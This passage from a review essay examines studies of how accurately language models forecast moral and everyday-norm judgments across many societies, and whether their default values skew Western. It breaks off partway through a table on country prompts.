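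The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest, since both find that models do worse outside the West and worst in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The stereotyping study measures distances, so its regional gap can't result from acts bunching together at one end of a scale. This makes it more likely that EvalMORAAL's gap is at least partly real. GPT-4o could put the 19 acts in roughly the right order for Morocco and still greatly misjudge how strongly Moroccans feel about purity.

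## Forecasts of how people judge concrete behaviour

Many of a community's moral standards concern smaller things than divorce or cheating on taxes, and they depend on the setting. For example, many people object to reading at a family dinner, though hardly anyone objects to reading in general. Researchers have tested whether models can predict these judgments, first in the United States and then in 90 societies. Others have tested models with short stories, dilemmas and film plots.

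### Everyday norms in the United States

In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate everyday behaviours are in particular situations. The survey paired each of 37 behaviours, such as belching, praying aloud and taking a selfie, with each of 15 situations, such as an elevator, a job interview and one's own room. The number of scenarios was therefore also 555. Each person rated 50 of them from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate").

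Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to forecast the average American rating of each scenario, and averaged its replies. The forecasts accounted for 89% of the variation in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. The researchers also measured how far each participant's own ratings were from the group's averages. GPT-4.5's forecasts were closer to those averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants.

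In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the averages than 99.5% of participants did, GPT-5 closer than 99.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 98.0%. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' forecasts, which lowered these figures to 98.7%, 97.8% and 96.0%. GPT-4.5's forecasts, when rounded, were still closer to the averages than the answers of 553 of the 555 participants.

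These percentages make the models look better than they are, because the participants were giving their own opinions, which differ, and weren't trying to forecast anything. The average for a typical scenario came from about 40 ratings and had a standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. An ordinary participant who reported her own view perfectly would therefore be about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice GPT-4.5's error.

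Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are reporting what they believe the shared standard is more than their own preference. This seems right for belching in an elevator, but it is less convincing for bringing a dog into a bar, where people's like or dislike of dogs may affect their ratings even when they know what others think.

The same research group later addressed the problem by having 320 people estimate the averages too. According to *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked about the population's average. But their mistakes differed, so pooling their estimates made them much more accurate. Pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Mixed groups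 of people and models gave the most accurate estimates.

Some of the models' errors in the first study were large. The table shows GPT-4.5's forecast minus the American average for five of the ten scenarios it predicted worst, along with the other models' errors on those five.

| Scenario | Americans' average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
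| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlate at between 0.29 and 0.60. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture when they rated reading in church, and that the models associate cinemas with kissing because of fiction. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but it is the politest way to talk during a film. The errors in the church and classroom cases may come more from misinterpreting a terse phrase than from lacking information about a norm. For example, a model that interprets reading in class as a pupil with a novel under the desk, where participants pictured a textbook, could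 still predict accurately how Americans judge each.

### The same task in 90 societies

Americans are probably the easiest people for these models to forecast, because so much of the training text is in English. Eriksson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the American study, used almost the same prompt for each of the 90 societies in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked the models five times to forecast each society's average rating of each of the survey's 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

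GPT-5, the first model tested, understated the differences between societies and forecast judgments more accurately for behaviours that people tend to find vulgar. Both patterns were publicly registered as predictions before GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested, and both held in all three models.

| Model | Within-country correlation | Across-country correlation | Compression | Mean absolute error | Level offset |
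|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

Within a typical country, the models rank the scenarios well, but they only weakly predict which countries judge a given scenario more strictly. The across-country correlation is below 0.30 for about half to two thirds of the scenarios, depending on the model.

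Sampling noise in the survey explains little of the models' error across countries. A forecaster who knew every society's true average would have a correlation of about 0.90 with the survey results. Correcting for this noise and for inconsistency in the models' replies raises their across-country correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

The compression figures are partly a consequence of the weak correlations. To minimise her squared errors, a forecaster who is unsure which countries are stricter should reduce the spread of her estimates until it equals the true spread multiplied by her correlation with the truth. With GPT-5's correlation of 0.27, that would mean a compression of about 0.27, but its actual figure is 0.49. The differences GPT-5 states between countries are therefore too large on average, given its weak correlation. This calculation treats all 150 scenarios as one, though they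 vary a good deal. Doubling the models' differences to match the survey's spread would make the forecasts worse.

Within one country, by contrast, the models exaggerate the differences between scenarios. They spread their ratings 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people do, rating mildly awkward behaviour as quite wrong and harmless behaviour as entirely fine.

Partly for that reason, the models would probably be less accurate than a forecast that ignored countries and used the scenario's international average for every society. The models' estimates for a scenario have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points between societies. That is a little under half the standard deviation in the survey, which must therefore be around 0.6. Using the international average would then miss by about half a point, compared with 0.68 to 0.93 for the models. This forecast has an unfair advantage, however,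 because its averages come from the survey itself.

On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4's forecasts were closer to a society's average ratings than 46% of its respondents' own ratings were. The share was 55% for GPT-5, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. In each model's worst society, it fell to between 2% and 17%. GPT-5 did better in the American comparison, where it beat 99% of individuals, though the scenarios and scale were different. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best record against individuals but the lowest across-country correlation in the table, so a model can evidently beat most of a country's inhabitants with a good general sense of how people behave and very little knowledge of the country.

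### Kissing, talking and reading the newspaper

The average correlation is weak, but it varies widely between behaviours. For GPT-5, the across-country correlation is 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Largely the same behaviours are easy or hard to predict for all four models.

The survey asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. Among those who answered that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, the share choosing "vulgar" has a correlation of 0.88 with the models' average accuracy across the 15 behaviours. The correlation remains when the researchers control for how much societies differ on each scenario, and it doesn't depend on kissing alone. Neither of the other two objections predicts accuracy in the same way.

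Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so the training text contains more about those differences. Another possibility is that a rough idea of how conservative each country is works well for predicting judgments of kissing in a park but doesn't help with bargaining in a restaurant. With only 15 behaviours, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

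### Are the models better at rich countries?

At first sight, the models predict more accurately for societies that score higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index. With each society's level offset removed, the models' error correlates with the index at −0.52 to −0.77 across the 85 societies that have an index value.

More developed societies tend to have norms closer to the international average, and their people tend to rate the 150 scenarios further apart. The models exaggerate the differences between scenarios in every society, so their forecasts fit best where people draw sharp distinctions. When Eriksson and colleagues allow for both properties, a society's development has only a small remaining link with error in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no link distinguishable from chance in the other two models. They warn that development and the spread of ratings are closely correlated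 (0.71), so the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

A different calculation in their supplement measures how much of what is distinctive about each society's norms a model reproduces, where 1 would mean all of it and 0 none. Depending on the model, the average is 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies, 0.18 to 0.33 for African ones and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. The models therefore reproduced about as little of what sets a Western society apart as of what sets an African one apart. They still ranked the scenarios better within Western societies, with average correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 in African ones. Much of the West's apparent advantage on everyday norms may therefore come from having norms that resemble the models' general picture of how people behave.

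### Local languages, students and the past

English prompts might not elicit everything a model has learned about a society such as Turkey. The researchers therefore prompted each model in the local language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations. Across-country correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models predicted larger differences between societies. Claude Opus 4.6 changed most, with compression going from 0.41 to 0.82.

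Much of that extra spread may have little to do with the societies. In a further test, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using Turkish for all four raised the repeatable part of Claude's compression from 0.41 to 0.74, although the prompts added no information about any of the countries. When the researchers asked about each country in its own language, the differences between countries followed the survey's a little more closely in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no more closely in the other two models. Both improvements were within their margins of error.

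Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't account for any difference between them. The survey found differences, but none of the four models recovered them in either language. On the measure where 1 means full recovery, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. At least on the scenarios tested, the models treated the two countries' everyday norms as more or less interchangeable.

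Most of the survey's respondents were students, but the prompt asked about people in general, and this mismatch might explain the weak correlation. Eriksson and colleagues checked this in 54 societies by asking GPT-5 about university students specifically. Its answers changed noticeably, but their correlation across countries with the students' actual averages was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt said "people". The samples could still be unrepresentative in other ways, and a nationally representative survey of everyday norms would be a better test.

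The researchers also tested whether models can estimate how norms have changed. An earlier survey from 2000 to 2003 covered 26 of the societies and 120 of the scenarios, so they asked each model to estimate ratings for today and for twenty years ago. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of scenarios. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that, at 65%. GPT-5's only clear success was predicting that wearing headphones has become more acceptable. Without the headphone scenarios, its estimated changes had no positive correlation with the measured ones.

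### Missing knowledge or the wrong question?

The models may lack information about particular societies, or they may have it but fail to use it when answering this kind of prompt. Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. The gains from prompting in local languages suggest that the English prompt doesn't draw out all the information the models have. But asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is, or using a scale from 0 to 100, left the across-country correlations between 0.22 and 0.33 on the 30 scenarios they tried.

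The study had GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do some reasoning before each answer, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered immediately. The two that reasoned have the higher across-country correlations, which suggests that reasoning may help, but they differ from the other two in many other ways. The prompts also asked all four models for only a number. A model that first wrote down relevant facts about restaurants in Mongolia, or looked something up, might do better, and so might newer models released since.

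When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own forecasts for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its forecast for Australia, with the United States second. But when the researchers compared these default answers with what people actually said, Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

### Etiquette stories, with and without the rule

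A forecast can fail because the model hasn't learned the local rule or because it fails to apply the rule to the case, and a rating of one behaviour can't show which. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests for the two problems separately. It takes etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members, and uses GPT-4 to turn them into 2,633 very short stories that name no country.

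In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model must judge whether this is acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neutral". One version of the prompt gives only the country, Egypt. Another adds a general value, respect for the host's effort. A third gives the rule itself, which is to leave a little food on the plate, and this makes it plain that the answer is "no".

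The best models were right 51% to 56% of the time when given only the country, and 59% to 63% when also given the value. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. When given the rule, GPT-4 was right 87.6% of the time, Mistral 7B 81.8% and Llama 2 70B 71.3%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. Two graduate students who were given the rule scored 95.6%. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% on stories about their own countries when given just the country and the value, but they judged only 12 stories per country.

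These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The more lasting result is that they failed in two ways. Most failures came from not knowing the rule, since supplying it helped so much, but even with the rule the models misjudged a fair number of cases that people found easy. Without the rule, the stronger models scored higher on stories about English-speaking countries than on those about African and Islamic ones. Gifts were the hardest topic because the rules specify details of number, colour and wrapping.

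Part of the second gap comes from the "neutral" answer, which the best models got right only 42% of the time even when they were given the rule. A story is neutral if it neither follows nor breaks the norm in question. In one example set in Mexico, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting the food. The correct answer is "neutral", so a model that answers "acceptable" is marked wrong, even though Mexicans would probably find Alex's behaviour acceptable.

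NormAd's answers also come from an etiquette guide, which records the dominant custom in each country. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the guide leaves out variation by region and class. NormAd therefore tests whether a model can apply a country's stated rule to a case, while the 90-society study tests whether it can forecast how strongly people in a society feel. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

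### Dilemmas judged by native speakers

Moral dilemmas are harder than etiquette because people have to weigh conflicting considerations. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their datasets, UniMoral, contains dilemmas that speakers of each language judged in that language, so comparing the models with people doesn't depend on translation. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with the majority verdict using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

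| Language | F1 on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The scores vary widely, and the Hindi score is suspiciously low. On a yes-or-no question with evenly divided answers, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33. Some models may have done nearly that in Hindi, in which case the score reflects trouble with the language rather than a misunderstanding of Indian morality. Majority verdicts are also easier to match where people agree more, and F1 scores don't adjust for that.

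The models do not always do best in English. On a set of Chinese dilemmas that the researchers translated into the other languages, they did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Chinese annotators supplied the verdicts, so this result is odd if language gives a model access to a community's morals.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used a second model to classify the reasons given by the best-scoring model, Qwen3.5 27B. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where duty was the most common. They also tested whether the moral values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values did. This would be clearer evidence against the models if the same values had been shown to predict the people's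 own choices.

The researchers looked for possible sources of the reasoning by searching OLMo 2's public training data for phrases from its answers. Only about 3% of the wording matched exactly. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer (89% for Chinese), yet the arguments were much alike across languages. This makes it less likely that the models reason alike simply because they repeat the same English pages, though a matching phrase doesn't prove that a page influenced an answer.

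This is not strictly a forecasting test, because the prompt is a question in Hindi about whether an action is permissible, not about what Hindi speakers would say. The study adds to ratings of single acts by examining the reasons, which seem to differ less between languages than the verdicts do.

### The lessons people draw from stories

People also learn and pass on standards through stories, often without the lesson being stated. Someone who hears Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, or that those who have plenty should share. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected such lessons for 14 novels, each from a different country. They translated a plot summary of each novel into 14 languages, and three people per language wrote a moral for each summary, 588 in all. They then prompted models to answer as a native speaker from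 the same country.

A program scored how similar any two morals were in meaning. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to people's morals than people's morals were to each other. In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers preferred GPT-4o's to human ones under every condition, including when the human author came from the reader's own country.

But the models produced similar morals in every language. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. The models' morals leaned towards widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and featured power, achievement and pleasure less than people's did. Wu and Piper conclude that the models capture typical human interpretations but not their diversity.

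It's less clear that the missing diversity is cultural. Morals written by two people in the same language were barely more similar than morals written by two people in different languages (about 0.43 versus 0.42), and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all the variation in the human morals was between individuals. GPT-4o's 14 morals have, in a sense, a single author, while the human ones have hundreds, so we would expect the model's to be more alike even if it understood all 14 cultures perfectly. Asking the model for several morals in the same language would have shown how much of the similarity is due to its style.

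### Norms drawn from films

In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) took the plots of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and asked people from those countries to write down the social norms that each plot brought to mind. They gave GPT-4o the same task. Other people from each country then rated the norms without having to predict anyone's opinion. Most of the writers and raters were living in English-speaking countries, so the researchers first showed them pictures of flags, festivals and historical sites to remind them of their home culture.

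The raters found GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as the human ones. The scores were identical for India and Iran, and the human rules scored slightly higher for China. However, the model's rules were more generic. Accuracy ratings alone would not reveal this, because a rule that is true everywhere is also accurate for Iran. Telling the model which country to think of made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already made the country clear.

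The raters also found people's own rules more stereotypical than GPT-4o's. Rules rated as more specific tended to be rated as more stereotypical (correlation 0.46), so a model that avoids clichés may also lose local detail.

Stereotypes reappeared when the researchers reversed the task. They gave GPT-4o rules that the raters had found stereotypical, along with a few that contradict a stereotype, and asked it to rate them as a person from each country. Answering as a Chinese person, it mostly disagreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", whereas Chinese raters moderately agreed. It answered confidently that Iranians discourage young bachelors from living alone, but Iranian raters were divided. It also answered that Indians approve of marrying within one's religion. Indian raters did approve, although they considered the rule a stereotype, so a stereotype can be an accurate forecast.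 Liu and colleagues take these answers as evidence that safety training hides stereotypes without removing them. They illustrate this with four of the 338 rules, which shows that it happens but not how often.

GPT-4o's default ratings of the film rules were closest to the ratings it gave when answering as an American. On a measure where 0 means identical answers, the distance was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. As in the 90-society study, this compares the model's default answers with its own imitations of people from each country, not with the film raters' answers.

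## Whose values models express when no country is named

Default answers show which moral views a model gives people who ask for an opinion or advice without saying where they live. Unlike forecasts, these answers can't be right or wrong about a country.

A model whose default judgments are Western can still predict other people's judgments fairly well. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to rate the 19 acts in the World Values Survey (WVS). Five models refused to rate some of the acts. The other 15 all gave ratings closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents. One of those 15, Llama 3.3 70B, was among the best forecasters of Pew's national averages in EvalMORAAL.

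### "Which Humans?"

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, measured how much the answers of one of OpenAI's GPT models differed from those of people in 65 countries. They asked the model the questions in wave 7 of the WVS and sampled 1,000 answers to each, roughly the number of people surveyed in a country. The cleaned data had 262 variables, covering morality and many other topics, including trust, religion and politics. They put these variables on a common scale and calculated the Euclidean distance between each pair of populations, counting the model as a population.

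The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that includes Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The paper's best-known figure, a correlation of −0.70, comes from a second calculation. For each country, the researchers correlated the model's answers with the national averages across all the variables. They then correlated these results with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 countries. The model's answers resembled people's answers less in countries that were culturally farther from the United States.

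This adds less to the first result than it seems to, because the cultural distances come from earlier waves of the same survey. Anyone who answers much as Americans do will tend to be a poor match for people in countries whose answers are very different. The model's resemblance to a country also correlated at 0.85 with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and national income per head, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. Since development predicts the resemblance better than distance from the United States does, the model's answers may have been typical of rich countries rather than specifically American.

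Atari and colleagues also asked the model to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in Western countries do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. Since the prompt asked about an average person, the list is closer to a prediction than to a default answer. It is a poor prediction, because most of the world's people aren't Western.

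### Newer models and a questionnaire about work

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight later models with Hofstede's questionnaire. Its 24 questions concern such things as job security, relations with bosses, free time and national pride, so the results say more about work and social values than about moral judgment. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times. Formulas then turn the average answers into scores on six cultural dimensions, for example:

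individualism = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

Here m04 is the average answer to question 4, and C is a constant. Luther and Brown calculate the distance between a model and a country by adding up the absolute differences on the six dimensions. They call a total below 90 a strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 a soft one.

| Model, no country named | Closest of six countries | Distance |
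|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |
| Mistral Large | None within 120 | – |

Over all eight models, the average distance was 128 points to the United States, about 141 to Iran, 159 to India and 164 to France, with Japan and China farther still. The United States was closest, but a general Western bias would not explain why France was farther away than Iran and India.

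The method may explain some of this. If the average answer to one question changes by one point, the score on that dimension moves by 25 to 40 points. Luther and Brown also choose each constant C so that the midpoint of the calculated scores is 50. How close a model's scores are to a country's therefore depends partly on which other models and prompts the study includes.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a parallel study of six models and two countries by the same researchers, gives some idea of how stable the distances are. DeepSeek-V3 was 69 points from the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76, so here the newer model was more distant. The broad result, that models are closer to the United States than to China, held up better. With English prompts, the six models were on average 109 points from the United States and 225 from China. With Chinese prompts, the averages were 145 and 191.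 GPT-4 was again an exception, closer to China than to the United States even with English prompts.

To make sure the models would answer, Luther and Brown changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" in the parallel study. The models were therefore describing an unspecified average person and might have answered differently if asked for their own opinions.

### Values in free text

People usually ask chatbots for advice in ordinary sentences, and a model's prose may express different values from its multiple-choice answers. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compare prose with the WVS. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered open questions on topics such as abortion. A second model classified each reply as agreeing with a statement like "Abortion is never justifiable" (scored 1), conflicting with it (−1) or doing neither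 (0). A weighted sum of these scores placed the reply on the Inglehart–Welzel map's scale from traditional to secular values.

The paper's figures are more mixed than its abstract, which stresses misalignment for non-WEIRD nations. The typical error was 0.16 for Venezuela and 0.31 for Nigeria, compared with 0.62 for the United States, 1.45 for Germany and 2.18 for Japan. The model's replies tended to be too traditional, so the errors were largest for the most secular countries. By another measure, the model did do best for Americans. Its replies accounted for 80% of the variation between Americans of different ages and sexes, but only 1% of the variation between such groups in Nigeria.

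The scoring is crude enough that "God is moderately important to me" counts as conflicting both with saying that God is very important and with saying that God is irrelevant. The prompts also told the model to be a particular person, such as a 30-year-old Nigerian woman, so these are not its default answers. The researchers collected replies to 20 descriptions that gave only an age, a sex or both, but left them out of the comparison with the survey.

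In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and their scores correlated moderately, at 0.58. The advice was most individualist when the prompt was in English and named no country. It was less individualist when the user wrote in another language or added a sentence such as "I am from India".

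Across all prompts, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures for the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey figures.

These comparisons with the survey need checking. The paper scores advice about marriage against WVS question 45, which it describes as a question about divorce. In wave 7, question 45 is about greater respect for authority, as the list of variables in Benkler and colleagues confirms, and the divorce question is number 185. Unless the number is a misprint, the paper compared advice about marriage with opinions about authority. Either way, the effect of naming a country doesn't depend on the survey.

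### Text online

One proposed cause of the skew is that so much of the web is in English. Kazemi and colleagues tested the role of online text with 21 country-language pairs, favouring languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Hausa and Shona. For each pair, they compared the language's share of the world's websites with each model's error rate on 94 World Values Survey questions. The share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text online as for those with the most.

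The link may be weaker for GPT-4o partly because it did better in rarer languages, but it also made more errors in some common ones, especially American English.

The study offers an explanation for inaccurate portrayals of a country, but its prompts named the country, so it gives only indirect evidence about the values models express when no country is named. Countries whose languages have many websites also tend to be rich, so wealth could account for some of the correlation. The researchers left Mandarin out of the results after finding an unusually high error rate for it. The Chinese questionnaire lacked 18 of the questions, which complicates the comparison, but excluding Mandarin also removed a widely used language that didn't fit the pattern.

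Experiments can show more directly that training text affects a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found state-coordinated media in public training data and ran training experiments to study its influence. They also found that commercial models answer more positively about China's leaders and institutions when the question is in Chinese. The study concerns political opinions, but moral opinions could plausibly enter a model the same way.

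*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that GPT-3, tested before developers added extensive fine-tuning and safety training, could produce output that inverted or overwrote the values in the texts it was given. If so, some of the skew existed before that training.

### Instruction tuning and raters

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant in two steps. First they train it on examples of good replies, which is called instruction tuning. Then they train it on preferences, often collected by asking human raters which of two replies is better. The raters could pass on their own values to the model in the second step.

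Santurkar and colleagues used American opinion surveys to study whose views language models express. According to *AI Political Opinions Differ from Most Americans*, a summary of their study, models trained on human feedback gave opinions more like those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and less like those of the population as a whole.

But the raters may matter less than the examples used earlier, in instruction tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that small Llama and Qwen models took during training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Instruction tuning changed these positions early. When they trained a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they used Alpaca,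 a set of machine-written tasks, neutral replies hardly increased and the model became more supportive of immigration.

Preference training usually changed the model's values much less, because the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets tend to express similar values. It did change them when the researchers built a dataset in which the two replies took clearly different positions. Raters can therefore influence a model's values, but only if they choose between replies that express different ones. The study didn't compare the models with national publics, so it shows when a model's positions form but not whether they become more Western.

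*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compares countries using persona prompts based on real WVS respondents. Ziaei divided the spread of the model's answers within each country by the spread of the respondents' answers. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was 1.21 in WEIRD countries and 1.22 elsewhere. After instruction tuning, it was 0.81 in WEIRD countries and 0.43 elsewhere, so the tuned model's answers varied too little, especially for people outside the West. Preference training did little to close the gap between the two groups. The small Qwen model in the study had a much smaller gap, at most 0.08, before Ziaei trained it on survey data.

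Instruction tuning also moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and tuned models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. Tuning made Llama more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. If tuning simply taught models Western individualism, all four should have become more likely to allow the preference.

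### The developer's country

Chinese rules require the country's models to embed socialist values, so their default answers might be closer to Chinese opinion. Haslett and colleagues tested this by comparing the ratings of ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the WVS.

The researchers first adjusted the ratings so that every person and every model had the same average and spread, which makes their similarity measure equivalent to a correlation over the 19 acts. The models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, so the developer's country made very little difference.

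The researchers also used a questionnaire about moral foundations, and again all the models were closer to Americans. But even the average Chinese ratings on this questionnaire were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's, so some of the models' apparent closeness to Americans may come from how the two groups answered. That can't explain all of it, because every model showed a larger gap than the Chinese averages did.

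Chinese and American companies may get similar results because they train their models on much of the same text, and perhaps on conversations with one another's chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made their models neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. Any company that trains on such conversations could unintentionally give its model an American model's habits. We can't tell from the similarity of the models' answers how much of this material the Chinese companies used.

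### Is the default really Western?

Studies that describe models' default values as Western place those values in different parts of the West. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues (2024) found GPT models' values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the answers of models told to respond as a "typical person" fell among those of Catholic European countries. These results could both be right, since the prompts and models differ, but neither shows that the models' answers match those of a particular public.

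A model's values can also be far from those of even the nearest country. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 WVS respondents on ten broad values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Its distance measure accounts for both the average and the spread of a population's values. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even their closest country. Nearly all of the gap came from differences in the averages.

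Models can still share the values of some individuals, because a country's average combines people who disagree, and a person can be far from every national average. Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five types and found that the larger commercial models tended to be closest to the type that values novelty, power and independence. About 10% of respondents belong to this type, though the share varies by country. A model could therefore resemble some people in Nigeria and some in Germany without being much like the average person in either country.

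The American evidence also suggests that models express the views of a particular section of the public. In the summary of Santurkar and colleagues' study, a score of 1 means that two groups have identical opinions. OpenAI's davinci model scored 0.791 against the American population, while the least typical demographic group scored 0.865, so the model was less like Americans in general than any of the groups studied. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal Americans, but a comparison within one country can't show whether they were even closer to liberals in Brazil or Sweden.

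A third possibility is that a model's default answers match its picture of Americans, accurate or not. The 90-society study found this pattern in three of its four models. Luther and Brown report that telling GPT-5 to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an American reduced its distance from the American scores only from 87 to 83. This fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence, because two sets of answers can be equally far from the American scores and still differ from each other. The 90-society study compared the two sets of answers directly, but only for everyday norms, and nobody seems to have done this for judgments of divorce or bribery.

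## Asking models to answer as, or for, a member of a community

The easiest remedy for a Western default is to tell the model which country to answer for, which takes one sentence and no retraining. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tried this for 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and much of the later work on country prompts starts from their results.

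### Country prompts on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues used the ten survey questions behind the two-axis Inglehart–Welzel map. Only two of the ten, on homosexuality and abortion, ask whether something is justifiable. The others cover topics like happiness, trust in other people and national pride. The researchers converted each model's ten answers into a point on the map and measured its straight-line distance from each country's point.

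Five OpenAI models first answered as "an average human being", and then as one born and living in a named country. For every model except GPT-3, the results are averages over ten wordings, such as "typical person" and "individual".

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries where naming it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
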